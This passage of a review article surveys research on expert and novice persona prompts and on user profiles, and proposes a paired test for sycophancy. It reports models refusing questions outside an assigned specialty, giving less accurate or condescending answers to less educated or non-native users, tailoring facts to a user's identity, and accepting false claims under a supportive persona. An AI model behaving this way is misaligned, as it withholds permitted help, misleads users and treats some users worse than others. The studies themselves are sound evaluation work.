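Basil and colleagues at the Wharton School ran a more demanding test on six commercial models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini, o4-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They used the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, on which people with a PhD in the relevant field score 65% and skilled outsiders with web access score 34%. They added 300 questions on engineering, law and chemistry from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. Each model answered every question 25 times under each prompt, because a model's answer to the same question can vary between runs.

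The roles included "world-class" experts in subjects from physics to history. They also included three roles with little knowledge: a layperson, a young child who sometimes mixes things up, and a "4-year-old toddler who thinks the moon is made of cheese".

On GPQA, no expert role reliably improved any model, even when the expertise matched the question. On MMLU-Pro, five of the six models showed no significant gain from any expert role, and there were nine significant losses. Five expert roles helped the sixth model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, with the engineering expert raising its accuracy by 8.9 percentage points (95% interval 3.3 to 14.8). Gemini 2.5 Flash, the next model in the family, showed no such benefit.

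The only significant improvement on GPQA was for Gemini 2.5 Flash in the role of a young child, which scored 9.8 points above the baseline (p = 0.005). Basil and colleagues call this a quirk of the model, but it may be random variation. Eleven roles and six models allow up to 66 comparisons with the baseline. If no role had any effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one p-value that low would be about 28%.

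More seriously, Gemini 2.5 Flash often declined to answer when its assigned expertise didn't match the question, such as when it played an economist and was asked about physics. It declined in an average of 10.56 of the 25 trials, usually citing a lack of relevant knowledge. A company that assigns one narrow role to a general-purpose chatbot could see the same refusals when users ask about other subjects.

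The study has two limits as evidence about expert roles. Every run, including the baseline, used a system prompt that began "You are a very intelligent assistant", so the experiment measured what "physics expert" adds to "very intelligent", which may be less than it would add without that prompt. The published intervals also extend about six points either way, so the study could easily have missed a real gain of two or three points. The results are good evidence against a large general benefit on hard factual questions, but weaker evidence that the benefit is exactly zero.

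### Losses in knowledge and gains in style

Hu and colleagues looked for benefits and harms from expert personas in six small open models: Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8x7B, and versions of Qwen and Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning. They wrote each persona at several lengths, from a label such as "You are a mathematician" to a description of about 150 tokens covering the expert's knowledge, habits and priorities.

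On MMLU, accuracy fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with the label and 66.3% with the long description. The baseline matches Qwen 2.5 7B. The researchers counted whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model rated most probable as its answer. Because the model did not write out a response, it could not reason its way to a better choice.

The researchers tested written answers on MT-Bench, which has 80 two-part tasks in eight categories, and had another language model mark them from 1 to 10. Long expert personas raised the average mark by 0.65 for extracting information from a text, 0.60 for science and 0.40 for reasoning. Marks for writing and role-play also rose, but marks fell by 0.65 for coding, 0.20 for humanities and 0.10 for mathematics. In one writing task, an email asking a supervisor for feedback on a report, the persona led the model to add a subject line and list the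 points to comment on. A separate "Safety Monitor" persona raised the share of harmful requests refused on JailbreakBench from 53.2% to 70.9% (from 42 to 56 of 79 prompts). That persona told the model to watch for dangerous content, so the improvement is weak evidence about the effect of expertise itself.

In one of their examples of a loss, they asked Mistral for the probability of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice. Two dice can land in 6 × 6 = 36 ways, and only 1 + 1 gives a total below 3, so the answer is 1 − 1/36 = 35/36. Without a persona, Mistral used this reasoning and received 9 out of 10. With the mathematician persona, it stated that "3 + 6 = 9 outcomes" gave a total below 3, and received 1.5. The longer versions of this persona included an instruction to double-check every calculation, but the model could evidently imitate a careful mathematician's manner without doing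 the checking.

Each MT-Bench category contains only ten tasks, so one error of this size can lower a category's average by 0.75, more than any of the changes above. Mistral's mathematics average fell much further, from 9.05 to 6.10. Yet when Mistral itself compared the answers, it rated the persona's version better in 68 of 100 cases, which Hu and colleagues attribute to a preference for long, elaborate answers. People who try an expert role and like the result may also be mistaking length and elaboration for quality.

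The paper's results for individual models are more mixed than its claim that personas consistently help with tasks such as writing. The table compares each model's default with an expert persona chosen to match the task. The refusal figures are averages over three sets of harmful requests.

| Model | MMLU | Writing | Extraction | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 71.7% → 69.0% | 7.20 → 7.30 | 6.15 → 6.35 | 60.3% → 67.3% |
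| Mistral 7B | 59.8% → 58.4% | 8.05 → 7.45 | 8.98 → 6.25 | 85.5% → 87.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.4% → 46.3% | 7.35 → 7.20 | 5.55 → 7.20 | 52.9% → 62.0% |
| R1-Llama 8B | 53.1% → 50.5% | 7.95 → 7.70 | 7.61 → 6.80 | 0.0% → 0.1% |
| R1-Qwen 7B | 52.6% → 34.4% | 7.60 → 6.25 | 7.00 → 6.90 | 0.0% → 0.0% |

MMLU accuracy fell in all five models, while writing improved in only one and extraction in two. Refusals rose in the three models that had kept their safety training.

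Llama's large drop on MMLU is probably not mainly a loss of knowledge. Its social science score fell from 77.3% to 21.8%, which is below the 25% expected from guessing but about what a model could score by almost always choosing the same letter. Hu and colleagues had no matching expert persona for those subjects, so they used a "genuinely helpful assistant" instead. The same persona lowered Llama's score on MMLU's miscellaneous subjects by only 6.2 points. Deleting Llama's default system prompt without adding a role also lowered its overall score, by 4.4 points, so some of the drop may come from losing the text that the persona replaced. The smaller losses in Qwen and Mistral are more plausibly an effect of playing a role.

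### What a role should change

Whether a persona has worked depends on what the prompt's writer wanted it to do. *Principled Personas* requires an expert persona to do at least as well in its subject as the model does without a persona, in addition to meeting the paper's standard for relevant and irrelevant attributes. It also provides a way to measure each requirement.

The measure for experts compares a persona's accuracy on a task with the baseline:

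advantage = accuracy with the persona − accuracy without it

For irrelevant details, the measure is the lowest advantage among personas whose advantage should be zero. If twelve names change accuracy by between −4 and +1 points, the result is −4. For relevant attributes, the researchers compare the expected ranking with the observed one using Kendall's τ. This is the number of pairs in the expected order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. For example, if personas with primary, secondary, college and graduate education score 40%, 45%, 44% and 50%, five of the six pairs are in the expected order and one is reversed, so τ = (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67.

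The researchers tested nine open models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families on 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Expert personas met the researchers' criterion in 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the type of expert. The criterion counts every task where the expert made no significant difference as a success, which makes these results look more favorable than the Wharton results. Llama 3.1 70B had the best record. Moderately specialized experts significantly improved its accuracy in 37% of tasks and never significantly lowered it. Highly specialized experts hurt Gemma 2 27B's performance in 22% of tasks and helped in 11%.

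Irrelevant persona details affected performance far more than they should. The researchers told the models, for example, that their name was Gustavo or Yumi, or that their favorite color was green. Depending on the model, the worst name or color significantly changed performance in 14% to 59% of tasks, usually for the worse, and the largest drops were almost 30 percentage points. Llama 3.1 70B, which was very reliable with expert personas, was among the models most sensitive to colors.

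Choosing the worst of twelve names makes a loss of accuracy likely even if names have no effect. With independent comparisons and a 5% significance threshold, about a quarter of tasks would show a significant loss by chance. Chance could therefore explain the lower figures, but not 59%. A separate regression on all the results also found that names and colors lowered accuracy on average, which picking the worst case cannot produce.

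Relevant persona attributes raised accuracy as expected, but only slightly. Each additional level of education raised it by 0.7 percentage points on average, and each step from an unrelated expert towards a matching one raised it by 0.2 points. Moving from a broad expert ("math") to a narrower one ("real analysis") raised it by 0.8 points.

That last figure should be interpreted cautiously because Gemma 2 27B wrote the specialized personas after reading each question. The prompt for a rounding problem might therefore call the model an expert in "properties of the ceiling function", which hints at the kind of problem that follows. For the smaller models, the hint also came from a larger one. The experiment does not separate the effect of the hint from that of the role. Researchers could do so by adding a plain sentence, such as "This question is about the ceiling function", and comparing the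 scores.

### Depth, clarity and ignored instructions

In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,140 open-ended questions, which are closer to ordinary chatbot use than multiple-choice exams are. The questions covered medicine, psychology, finance, law, science and technology. GPT-4o mini answered each one with no role, with a one-line expert role, and with detailed roles from a library of 38. In the most successful version, a search program shortlisted roles and Gemini Flash chose the most suitable. Claude Haiku 4.5 then scored the answers from 1 to 5 without being shown which prompt had produced them.

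| Quality | No role | One-line expert | Selected detailed expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise depth | 3.638 | 3.823 | 3.923 |
| Clarity | 4.896 | 4.716 | 4.550 |
| Accuracy | 4.054 | 4.052 | 4.005 |
| Safety | 4.693 | 4.626 | 4.809 |

Expert roles made the answers deeper but harder to read, with about the same accuracy. The one-line role produced about two-thirds of the detailed role's gain in depth and about half of its loss in clarity, so the detailed role was worth using only when depth mattered most. An overall score would not have shown these changes, because the gains and losses nearly cancel out.

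Whether an expert role raised the overall score depended on the type of question. On requests for advice, such as whether to worry about chest pain on the stairs, the selected expert scored slightly higher than no role (4.403 against 4.376). On requests for an explanation, such as how higher interest rates reduce inflation, the expert scored lower than no role, and the gap was wider (4.319 against 4.435). Both differences are small on a five-point scale, and the scores come from a single judge whose ratings may reflect professional language rather than expertise. The judge also had no answer key, so its accuracy ratings are much weaker evidence than scores on GPQA or MMLU.

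The most recent evidence comes from *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2026). The researchers searched ChatGPT conversation logs for requests in which real users had assigned a role and then asked for something substantial. They copied each request without the role, added the same checkable constraints to both versions, such as "no commas" or "exactly 8 sentences", and used a simulated user to extend the conversation to between three and five turns. They tested eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash.

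Roles increased the depth of expertise by 18 to 20 points out of 100 in four Qwen 3.5 models, by 10.5 in Gemini and by 7.7 in GPT-5.4, but barely changed it in Llama 3.3 70B and Claude. In one case, adding only "as a data scientist" to a request about detecting sepsis in patients with brain and spinal injuries changed the response from a generic prediction program to one that accounted for the danger of giving fluids to someone with a swollen brain.

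When given a role, all eight models became much worse at obeying explicit constraints. The share of answers that satisfied them fell by between 17 percentage points (Claude) and 30 (Llama). A program checked compliance, so the drop does not reflect a judge's preferences, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for answer length. Most of the drop came from constraints on content rather than form. Ji and colleagues do not establish why a few words about a role have such a large effect, and the result deserves replication. For Claude, at least, the role produced no measurable gain in depth to offset the drop.

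Their evidence on truthfulness is less clear. Scores for domain correctness rose in seven of the eight models, but the direction of the effect changed when other models judged the answers. Answers written in a role also tended to contain slightly more statistics, institutions and citations that nothing in the conversation supported. This difference disappeared after adjustment for length, but readers still receive the longer answers, with the extra unsupported details in them.

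### Why the findings differ

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from the different tasks the studies set. Multiple-choice questions leave little for a role to improve, because the model either selects the right option or does not, and telling it that it is an expert adds no subject knowledge. Open questions let the model decide what to mention, how much detail to give and which risks to raise. An expert role can change those decisions without adding knowledge. The comparisons also differed. Salewski and colleagues found that expert roles outperformed other roles, whereas later studies compared expert roles with the default, so the results can be compatible.

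The effect of a persona also depends on the model, in ways that are hard to predict. Every persona that Hu and colleagues tried, whatever its field, tended to raise the reasoning, coding and science scores of the two models with DeepSeek-R1's reasoning training. The Llama version scored 5.35 for reasoning by default, 6.35 as a matching expert and 6.24 on average across all 12 personas. If personas from unrelated fields help almost as much as a matching expert, the benefit probably comes from having more text in the prompt or from some change in the model's style of working. Testing only the matching expert would have made expertise look like the cause.

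In Hu and colleagues' experiments, longer persona descriptions brought larger gains in style and refusals but also larger losses on MMLU. Anthropic's old advice to add as much detail as possible could therefore suit a writing assistant but not a quiz. Detail also doesn't require length, since the specialized experts in *Principled Personas* were only a few words long. Some of the details in a 150-token persona are instructions about format or caution that would work just as well without the role.

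### Novice roles and fidelity

In the Wharton study, the toddler and layperson roles often lowered accuracy. On GPQA, o4-mini did worse in all three novice roles, and GPT-4o did worse as the toddler. On MMLU-Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse as the toddler and the layperson. Basil and colleagues describe this as harm and note that it was greater when the role implied more ignorance.

A novice persona's lower accuracy is harmful only if the user wanted correct answers. A model playing a four-year-old who believes the moon is made of cheese should fail at quantum chemistry, just as one playing a medieval peasant should blame the plague on bad air. By the standard of *Principled Personas*, the toddler's low score is faithful to the role, because age and education are relevant to the task, unlike disability and religion in *Bias Runs Deep*. The layperson is a similar case, because "no special training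 in this subject" directly describes the persona's knowledge.

When models write freely, they can clearly match the knowledge expected of a persona. Salewski and colleagues had ChatGPT describe types of car while playing people of different ages, and a second program tried to match photographs to the descriptions. It identified about 4% of the cars from the two-year-old's descriptions and 54.9% from the 20-year-old's.

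More often, it is hard to make a capable model perform badly enough. Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, had six models take a Norwegian reading test as a typical fifth-grader and warned them that the student "may not always answer correctly". Real pupils in grades 4 to 6 answered 68.7% of the questions correctly. The models scored between 95.6% and 98.5%, and within each pair of related models, the more capable one was further from the pupils. Random guessing scored 37.8%, but it reproduced the spread of the pupils' scores better than any of the models. A publisher that tested a new exam on these simulated pupils would conclude that almost every question was too easy.

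Explicit instructions to make mistakes lower accuracy in some models but not others. In *Can LLMs Simulate Personas with Reversed Performance?*, Senthil Kumar, Yan and colleagues (2025) prompted models to play a pupil who makes careless errors, counts on fingers and gives up quickly. Teachers could use such a character to let students practice explaining mathematics. On 100 grade-school problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 99.0% to 74.0% and GPT-4o's from 97.6% to 79.3%. OpenAI's o1 stayed at 99.0%, although its writing changed noticeably to a weaker pupil's style.

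The role affected some of these models less than one would expect from the Wharton questions, possibly because the problems were easy for them. A persona has to shift a model's probabilities a long way to change an answer that is nearly certain, whereas a small shift is enough on a PhD-level question where several options may look plausible.

A developer who writes "You are a ten-year-old" to get simple language may, with some models, also get answers limited to a ten-year-old's knowledge. "You are talking to a ten-year-old" asks for simple language without telling the model to know less. None of these studies compared the accuracy of these two prompts, but Zheng and colleagues found a small advantage for prompts that describe the audience, which suggests the second may be more accurate.

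## Whether facts stay the same across personas and users

Suppose rents in a town rose 30% over five years, including 2% in the last year. A student and a retired landlord each ask four models how rents have changed, and every model has a profile of the person asking. The table shows invented answers.

| Model | Answer to the student | Answer to the landlord | Accurate | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
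| A | Up 30% in five years | Up 30% in five years | Both times | Yes |
| B | Down 5% in five years | Down 5% in five years | Neither time | Yes |
| C | Up 30% in five years | Up 2% last year | Both times | No |
| D | Up 30% in five years | Down 5% in five years | Once | No |

Model B would get a perfect score for factual consistency while misinforming everyone, and it would take an accuracy test to catch the errors. Model C would pass any fact-check, yet the student may conclude that rents are out of control and the landlord that they are hardly moving. A consistency test would detect that difference.

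### The same question from 100 people

In *ConsistencyAI*, Banyas, Sharma and colleagues (2025) looked for behavior like model C's. They asked 25 models for five facts on each of 15 topics, most of them political, such as abortion access, gun control and the trade deficit. They repeated each request for 100 synthetic people from a dataset that reflects the US population, each time adding the person's age, sex, education, occupation and other details to the prompt.

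A program converted each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compared every pair of responses by cosine similarity:

similarity = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here u and v are the lists for the two responses. The score is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. With a hundred people, there are up to 4,950 pairs of responses per topic. A model's overall score is an average across topics.

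Consistency scores ranged from 0.914 for Grok 4 to 0.672 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with an average of 0.856. Gemini was an outlier, since the next-lowest model scored 0.788. Newer models were not reliably more consistent. Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 0.873, while the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.832. Answers varied most on housing costs (0.821) and least on the trade deficit (0.925), for which the US government publishes standard monthly figures. Controversial topics did not always get less consistent answers. Those about crime rates among illegal immigrants were the second most consistent.

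These scores alone do not show that the profiles changed anything, because a model's answers also vary when the same person asks twice. As a control, the researchers asked each model one question 100 times for a single person. In 20 of the 25 models, answers were less similar when the person changed than when the person stayed the same. But when they compared only the names in the answers, such as organizations, overlap was lower when the person changed in 14 of the 25 models, close to an even split. They conclude that profiles mostly change what a model emphasizes, while many of the names stay the same.

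The control covers only one person and one topic, the health effects of genetically modified food. Answers on that topic were also more consistent than average in the main experiment (0.872), so comparing the control with all 15 topics would exaggerate the effect of the profiles.

The similarity score also mixes content with style. Asked whether the US–Mexico border is secure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave people under 21 simpler answers with analogies, such as comparing border documents to a library card. This lowered the similarity score, even though a teenager and an adult could have learned the same facts from the answers. Meanwhile, "rents rose 5%" and "rents fell 5%" might score as very similar because they share nearly all their words. Comparing the individual claims in each response would be a better test.

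### When tailoring becomes distortion

Qwen3-Max's answers to the border question opened either with enforcement, such as the work of Customs and Border Protection, or with geography, such as the border's length of about 1,954 miles. The people who received the enforcement answers were 39 years old on average and 51% female, while those who received the geography answers were 21 on average and 64% female.

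Banyas and colleagues take this to mean that the model associates age and sex with views on border control. The striking age gap may have nothing to do with politics. The model could be using geography to simplify the subject for teenagers, as Claude did with the library card. The difference between the sexes could easily be chance. Even if the 100 people had split evenly between the two groups, a gap of 13 points would arise about 18% of the time.

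Akpinar, Lee and colleagues (2025) accept in *Who's Asking?* that a model may adapt its phrasing and complexity to the user, but think the factual content should stay the same. This standard works well for questions with one short answer. It is harder to apply to a request for five facts, because any list of five leaves out most of what is true. Banyas and colleagues add that the reason for tailoring matters, and are more willing to accept answers tailored to children than answers tailored to the user's sex.

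A more practical test is whether two users who didn't ask for a slant would reach different conclusions about the question they asked. The border's length has almost no bearing on whether the border is secure, so an answer mostly about geography would be less useful but not misleading. Two answers from Qwen 3 about the Israeli–Palestinian conflict come closer to distortion. One stressed that Arab leaders rejected the UN partition plan, while the other described two national movements that both sought self-determination in the same territory. Both statements are accurate, but they suggest different views of who was responsible. The researchers do not link either answer to a particular kind of user, so the difference could be random. Fu and colleagues' study of news comments is stronger evidence that profiles lead to omissions, since comments left out one side's facts more than twice as often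 when the model was given the user's political identity.

### Identity without a profile

A model can also pick up a user's identity from the conversation. Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) tested this in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, using 8,011 real conversations between 1,396 people and chatbots from a dataset that records each person's demographics. They had Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B answer the same set of new questions after each conversation, as if continuing a chat with that person.

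The questions covered medical advice, legal rights, eligibility for US government benefits, politically charged facts, and starting salaries. In one medical question, the user has had a headache for two days and asks whether to see a doctor. On all but the salary questions, the models could answer only yes or no, and the researchers recorded the probability of each answer.

For every question, they tested whether the answers differed between a group and a reference group, such as women and men, after controlling for some other characteristics. A model's sensitivity to an identity was the share of questions with a significant difference:

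sensitivity = questions with a significant difference / all questions in the application

In some applications, sensitivity was above 50% for Black users compared with White users, and for women compared with men, whereas chance alone would give about 5%. Another test checked whether the differences pointed in a consistent direction across all the questions in an application.

| Application | Main differences |
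|---|---|
| Medical advice | Most non-White groups were more likely than White users to get advice to seek care, and older users were less likely than younger ones |
| Legal rights | Llama gave women and non-binary users more favorable answers than men, and Qwen gave Black users more favorable answers than White users |
| Benefits | Both models were less likely to tell women and non-binary users that they were eligible |
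| Political facts | Answers leaned more liberal for Hispanic, female and non-binary users, and more conservative for Black and older users |
| Salaries | Non-White and older users got lower figures, and Llama gave women higher ones than men |

A sensitivity of 50% can reflect tiny changes in probability rather than half the answers flipping, because even tiny changes can be statistically significant across thousands of conversations. The consistent differences by gender and ethnicity were mostly no larger than about 0.1 in log odds, which would move a 50% chance of "yes" to 52.5%. The largest average salary difference was just over $400. The researchers chose the medical and legal questions on which each model was least certain, so typical questions would probably show less sensitivity.

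The title's explanation, "the way you talk", is only one possibility, because the conversations differed in subject as well as style. Many were about the user's values or a controversial topic, and some users may have stated who they were. Most of the Black people in the dataset were from Africa, so the results for Black users may be weak evidence of how the models treat Black Americans.

Kearney and colleagues measured consistency, not accuracy, so they cannot say which group got worse information. They could have compared accuracy between groups on the benefits questions, because they had verified the correct answers.

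### Less education and less fluent English

Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) compared accuracy across users in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*. They put a short autobiography of the user before 817 TruthfulQA questions about common misconceptions and 1,000 SciQ science exam questions. One user was Dr. Sharon Williams, a neuroscientist with a Harvard PhD. Another was Alexei, from a small village in Russia, who wrote "I speak English but not fancy, yes?" The researchers tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B, all now old models.

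On TruthfulQA, all three models were significantly less accurate when given a biography of a less educated user or a non-native speaker than when given no biography. Accuracy dropped most for users who were both. But these biographies differed in many ways besides education and fluency, so the researchers wrote four more with identical hobbies and very similar language. The table shows accuracy on the science questions.

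| Model | No biography | US, more educated | Iran, more educated | US, less educated | Iran, less educated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.2% | 95.4% | 96.0% | 96.2% | 95.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 95.6% | 94.1% | 94.8% | 91.7% | 69.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 88.7% | 67.4% | 77.0% | 74.3% | 66.0% |

Claude's accuracy was 2.4 percentage points lower for the less educated American user than for the educated one, but 25.5 points lower for the less educated Iranian user than for the educated Iranian. GPT-4 showed no significant differences. Llama's accuracy fell by at least 11 points with every biography and was lower for the educated American than for the less educated one, so most of the drop seems to come from including any biography in the prompt. On TruthfulQA, however, Llama was more accurate for the less educated Iranian than with no biography (50.1% against 44.1%). The paper's conclusion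 that models underperform for vulnerable users therefore fits Claude much better than the other two models.

Some of Claude's lost accuracy came from refusals. It declined 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% without a biography. Without a biography, it correctly answered a question about the heat from nuclear bombs, but it told the Russian villager that it would rather talk about fishing or folk music. Of the replies to less educated users that the researchers checked by hand, 43.7% contained condescending or mocking language.

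In some of those replies, Claude seems instead to have treated the user profile as a persona to play. When Alexei asked how to beat inflation, Claude answered as Alexei, apparently imitating a villager's supposed ignorance: "In my village, we do not worry about such complicated money matters." The prompt contained only the biography and the question, and did not say that the biography described the user. This does not explain every case, since in other replies Claude addresses the user as "my friend" and still uses broken English. Running the same test with a clearly labeled profile would show how much of the loss remains.

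Nobody appears to have published a direct replication on current models. The closest study, by Akpinar and colleagues, tested six models on five sets of factual questions, adding one-sentence descriptions of the person asking. Accuracy usually fell when the description was unrelated to the question, as when an aspiring shipbroker asks where a German doctor studied, but could rise when the two matched. An irrelevant detail can therefore lower accuracy without any prejudice against the user, which fits Llama's results on the science questions.

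Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, studied fluency further, using about 191,000 versions of real writing requests and 34 open-weight models. The least fluent requests got noticeably worse answers. The models mirrored weaknesses in vocabulary and rhetoric but did not copy misspellings. This is good evidence that fluency affects writing help, though the study did not test factual accuracy. Memory features may create a similar problem even when the user gives no biography. *When Personalization Misleads* (2026) reports that stored traits and past conversations can pull a model towards false answers that suit the user.

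### Errors on questions a model can answer

Claude answered the bomb question correctly when it had no biography, so it had the knowledge. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) measured how often such failures occur. They asked Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each factual question six times, kept the questions that the model got right every time, and asked those again with different text before them.

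One set of ten prompts contained demands for truthful answers. Another set, which the researchers call the persona setting, contained requests for help in the voices of ten different people, including a nervous grandmother and an Australian. These prompts gave a character to the user rather than the model, so they are closer to a user profile than to a persona prompt.

The user voices produced wrong answers to between 4% and 13% of the questions, depending on the model and the question set. They averaged 8.1%, compared with 7.3% for the prompts that demanded truth, so most of the errors had little to do with who was asking. For example, after an instruction to be truthful and "meticulously accurate", Llama changed its answer for Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the Arctic fox. Some errors may not come from the added text at all, because the later prompts contained one worked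 example where the original test had three.

Within a model, the kind of prompt affected which errors occurred more than how many. Error rates were fairly similar across kinds of prompt, but any two kinds shared only 29% to 47% of their combined errors. Two users could therefore be about equally likely to get a wrong answer but be misinformed about different things.

Simhi and colleagues tested whether the models contained the knowledge needed to answer correctly by shifting their activations towards those that accompany correct answers. This fixed 13% to 21% of the errors on questions the models had previously answered correctly, compared with 5% to 7% on questions they had never answered correctly. The gap supports the distinction between these two kinds of error, although most errors of both kinds remained.

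### Whether an assigned character stays the same

When the persona belongs to the model, consistency can also refer to the character. Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens (2025), in *Are Economists Always More Introverted?*, gave five open models personas defined by happiness, occupation, personality or politics. The models answered surveys, wrote essays and social media posts, and chatted. GPT-4o then labeled the traits that came across in the written responses, and the researchers calculated how scattered the labels were:

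entropy = −Σ P(x) log P(x) / log n

P(x) is the share of responses with label x, and n is the number of possible labels. Entropy is 0 if every response gets the same label and 1 if the labels are evenly spread. If a persona seems happy in nine of ten responses and sad in one, the entropy is 0.47.

Llama 3.3 70B was very consistent when the persona specified happiness (0.07, where lower is more consistent), less so for occupation (0.23) and personality (0.27), and least for politics (0.40). In ordinary chat, the models did not express assigned traits significantly more consistently than traits the prompt had not mentioned. This is partly because the scoring treats a neutral response as inconsistent. A conservative character who discusses music without mentioning politics would score poorly, even though that is normal behavior.

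High consistency can also be a sign of stereotyping. When the prompt specified only a job, Qwen 2.5 32B played people in several occupations as extroverts but made the economist more introverted. The consistency measure also doesn't cover facts, so a model could play an economist with perfect consistency and still give a different inflation figure every time.

### When a correct fact is the error

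A model playing a medieval king should not explain how a smartphone works. *CHARM* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested such limits on a character's knowledge with 40 real and fictional characters from five cultural regions. Some questions involved things from after the character's time, and others people from outside the character's world.

The researchers first asked the model, in character, whether it knew of the thing or person. The right answer was always no, because the subject was beyond the character's knowledge. In a separate conversation, they asked a multiple-choice question about the same subject, where the right answer was to abstain. The last column of the table shows how often a model answered correctly in one conversation but not in the other.

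| Model | Recognized the limit | Abstained | Recognized it but still answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.3% | 18.9% | 72.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.9% | 45.2% | 50.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 94.0% | 64.4% | 33.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.1% | 37.5% | 52.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 87.8% | 41.1% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.6% | 59.5% | 24.7% |

All six models failed more often by ignoring a limit on the character's knowledge that they had recognized than by not recognizing it. Han and colleagues then looked at cases where the model should have abstained because the question was about someone outside the character's world, but gave the correct fact instead. To rule out lucky guesses, they had the model play that person and asked about them again. In five of the six models, 78% to 100% of the answers passed this check, so the models had the facts and failed to withhold them.

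That explanation fits GPT-5.5 better than GPT-4o. GPT-5.5 gave a correct but forbidden fact 519 times, while GPT-4o did so only 60 times, even though it abstained far less often. Most of GPT-4o's failures were probably ordinary wrong answers, which are mistakes both in and out of character.

CHARM concerns facts that a model learned in training. In games and simulations, a fact the character shouldn't know is often in the prompt, because the software describes the whole scene to the model. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a character who speaks no Spanish but is standing near two mechanics while they discuss in Spanish where a mirror is hidden. When a companion asks what they were talking about, the character mentions the mirror.

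Each of Zhang's 480 scenes has a twin that is identical except for the hidden fact, which makes it possible to subtract lucky guesses:

net use = share of replies with this scene's fact − share with the twin's fact

Across 11 open-weight models, net use was 67 percentage points for speech in a language the character didn't understand and 72 points for speech the character couldn't hear. When asked directly, most of these models correctly stated what the character could perceive. Five of the six proprietary models did much better. GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 stayed at or below 1 point in the main tests, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached 26 points when the prompt listed only the languages the character spoke. With more reasoning, this fell to 3 points.

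Good results in one format did not always carry over to another. Gemma 4 31B's net use for unheard speech rose from 0 to 62 points when Zhang changed only the layout of the scene description, and Qwen3.8 27B's rose from 9 to 68 when only the character description changed. A developer who tests a character in one prompt template and ships it in another could miss the problem.

Models leaked nearly as often when asked to write the line as the scene's author as when asked to play the character. Zhang suggests that models continue a scene as someone who can see all of it, as novelists do when they translate foreign speech for the reader. When the software replaced each hidden event with what the character could observe, such as two people speaking Spanish, net use in the open-weight models fell from 61 points to zero, and the characters still reported what they were allowed to know. Developers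 can do this with a secret in the scene, but when a model plays a medieval king, they cannot remove what it learned about smartphones in training.

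## Testing a persona prompt and reducing its side effects

A developer releasing an assistant with the persona "You are a supportive coach" needs to know whether the persona will make the model endorse users' mistakes. To find out, the developer has to send the same messages to the same model with and without the persona.

### A paired test

The developer first collects factual claims on subjects the assistant will cover, half true and half false. The developer puts each claim in a message from a confident user, such as "I'm sure that drinking water cures a sprained ankle," and writes a second version that asks about the same fact without taking a side. The model answers every message in a fresh conversation under four conditions: with no persona, with the coach, with an unrelated persona such as a train driver, and with neutral text about as long as the coach prompt, such as a description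 of the app's menus. The model version, settings and other instructions stay the same.

If the coach prompt tells the model to stay in character, the train driver prompt should too. Otherwise, a difference between the two personas could come from the role-play instruction. Jain and colleagues took this precaution by using the same preamble for all their agreeable characters, which told the model to respond exactly as the person described would.

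The table shows invented results for the confident messages, with a skeptical persona added in the last row. The gap is the share of true claims accepted minus the share of false claims accepted.

| Condition | Accepts false claims | Accepts true claims | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 30% | 95% | 65 |
| Neutral text | 32% | 95% | 63 |
| Train driver | 38% | 94% | 56 |
| Supportive coach | 50% | 97% | 47 |
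| Skeptic | 5% | 60% | 55 |

The coach accepts 20 percentage points more false claims than the model does without a persona. Extra text accounts for about 2 of these points and having any persona for another 6, which leaves 12 for the coach persona itself. The skeptic accepts almost no false claims, so it would score best on a test of only false claims. But it also rejects 40% of the true claims and separates true from false less well than the model without a persona. The gap between the shares of true and false claims accepted would be 0 for a model that accepted everything or rejected everything.

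The neutral questions help show whether the coach has become worse at facts or only easier to mislead. The messages should also match the assistant's job. Kelley and Riedl argue that evaluation has to take the model's role into account, since user profiles affected advice and debates differently. A coach that will give advice and also debate should therefore be tested on messages of each kind.

### How many claims the test needs

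The number of claims depends on how small an effect the developer wants to detect. Suppose the model accepts 30% of false claims without the coach, and the developer wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 50% at the usual 5% significance level. A standard formula gives the number needed in each condition:

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

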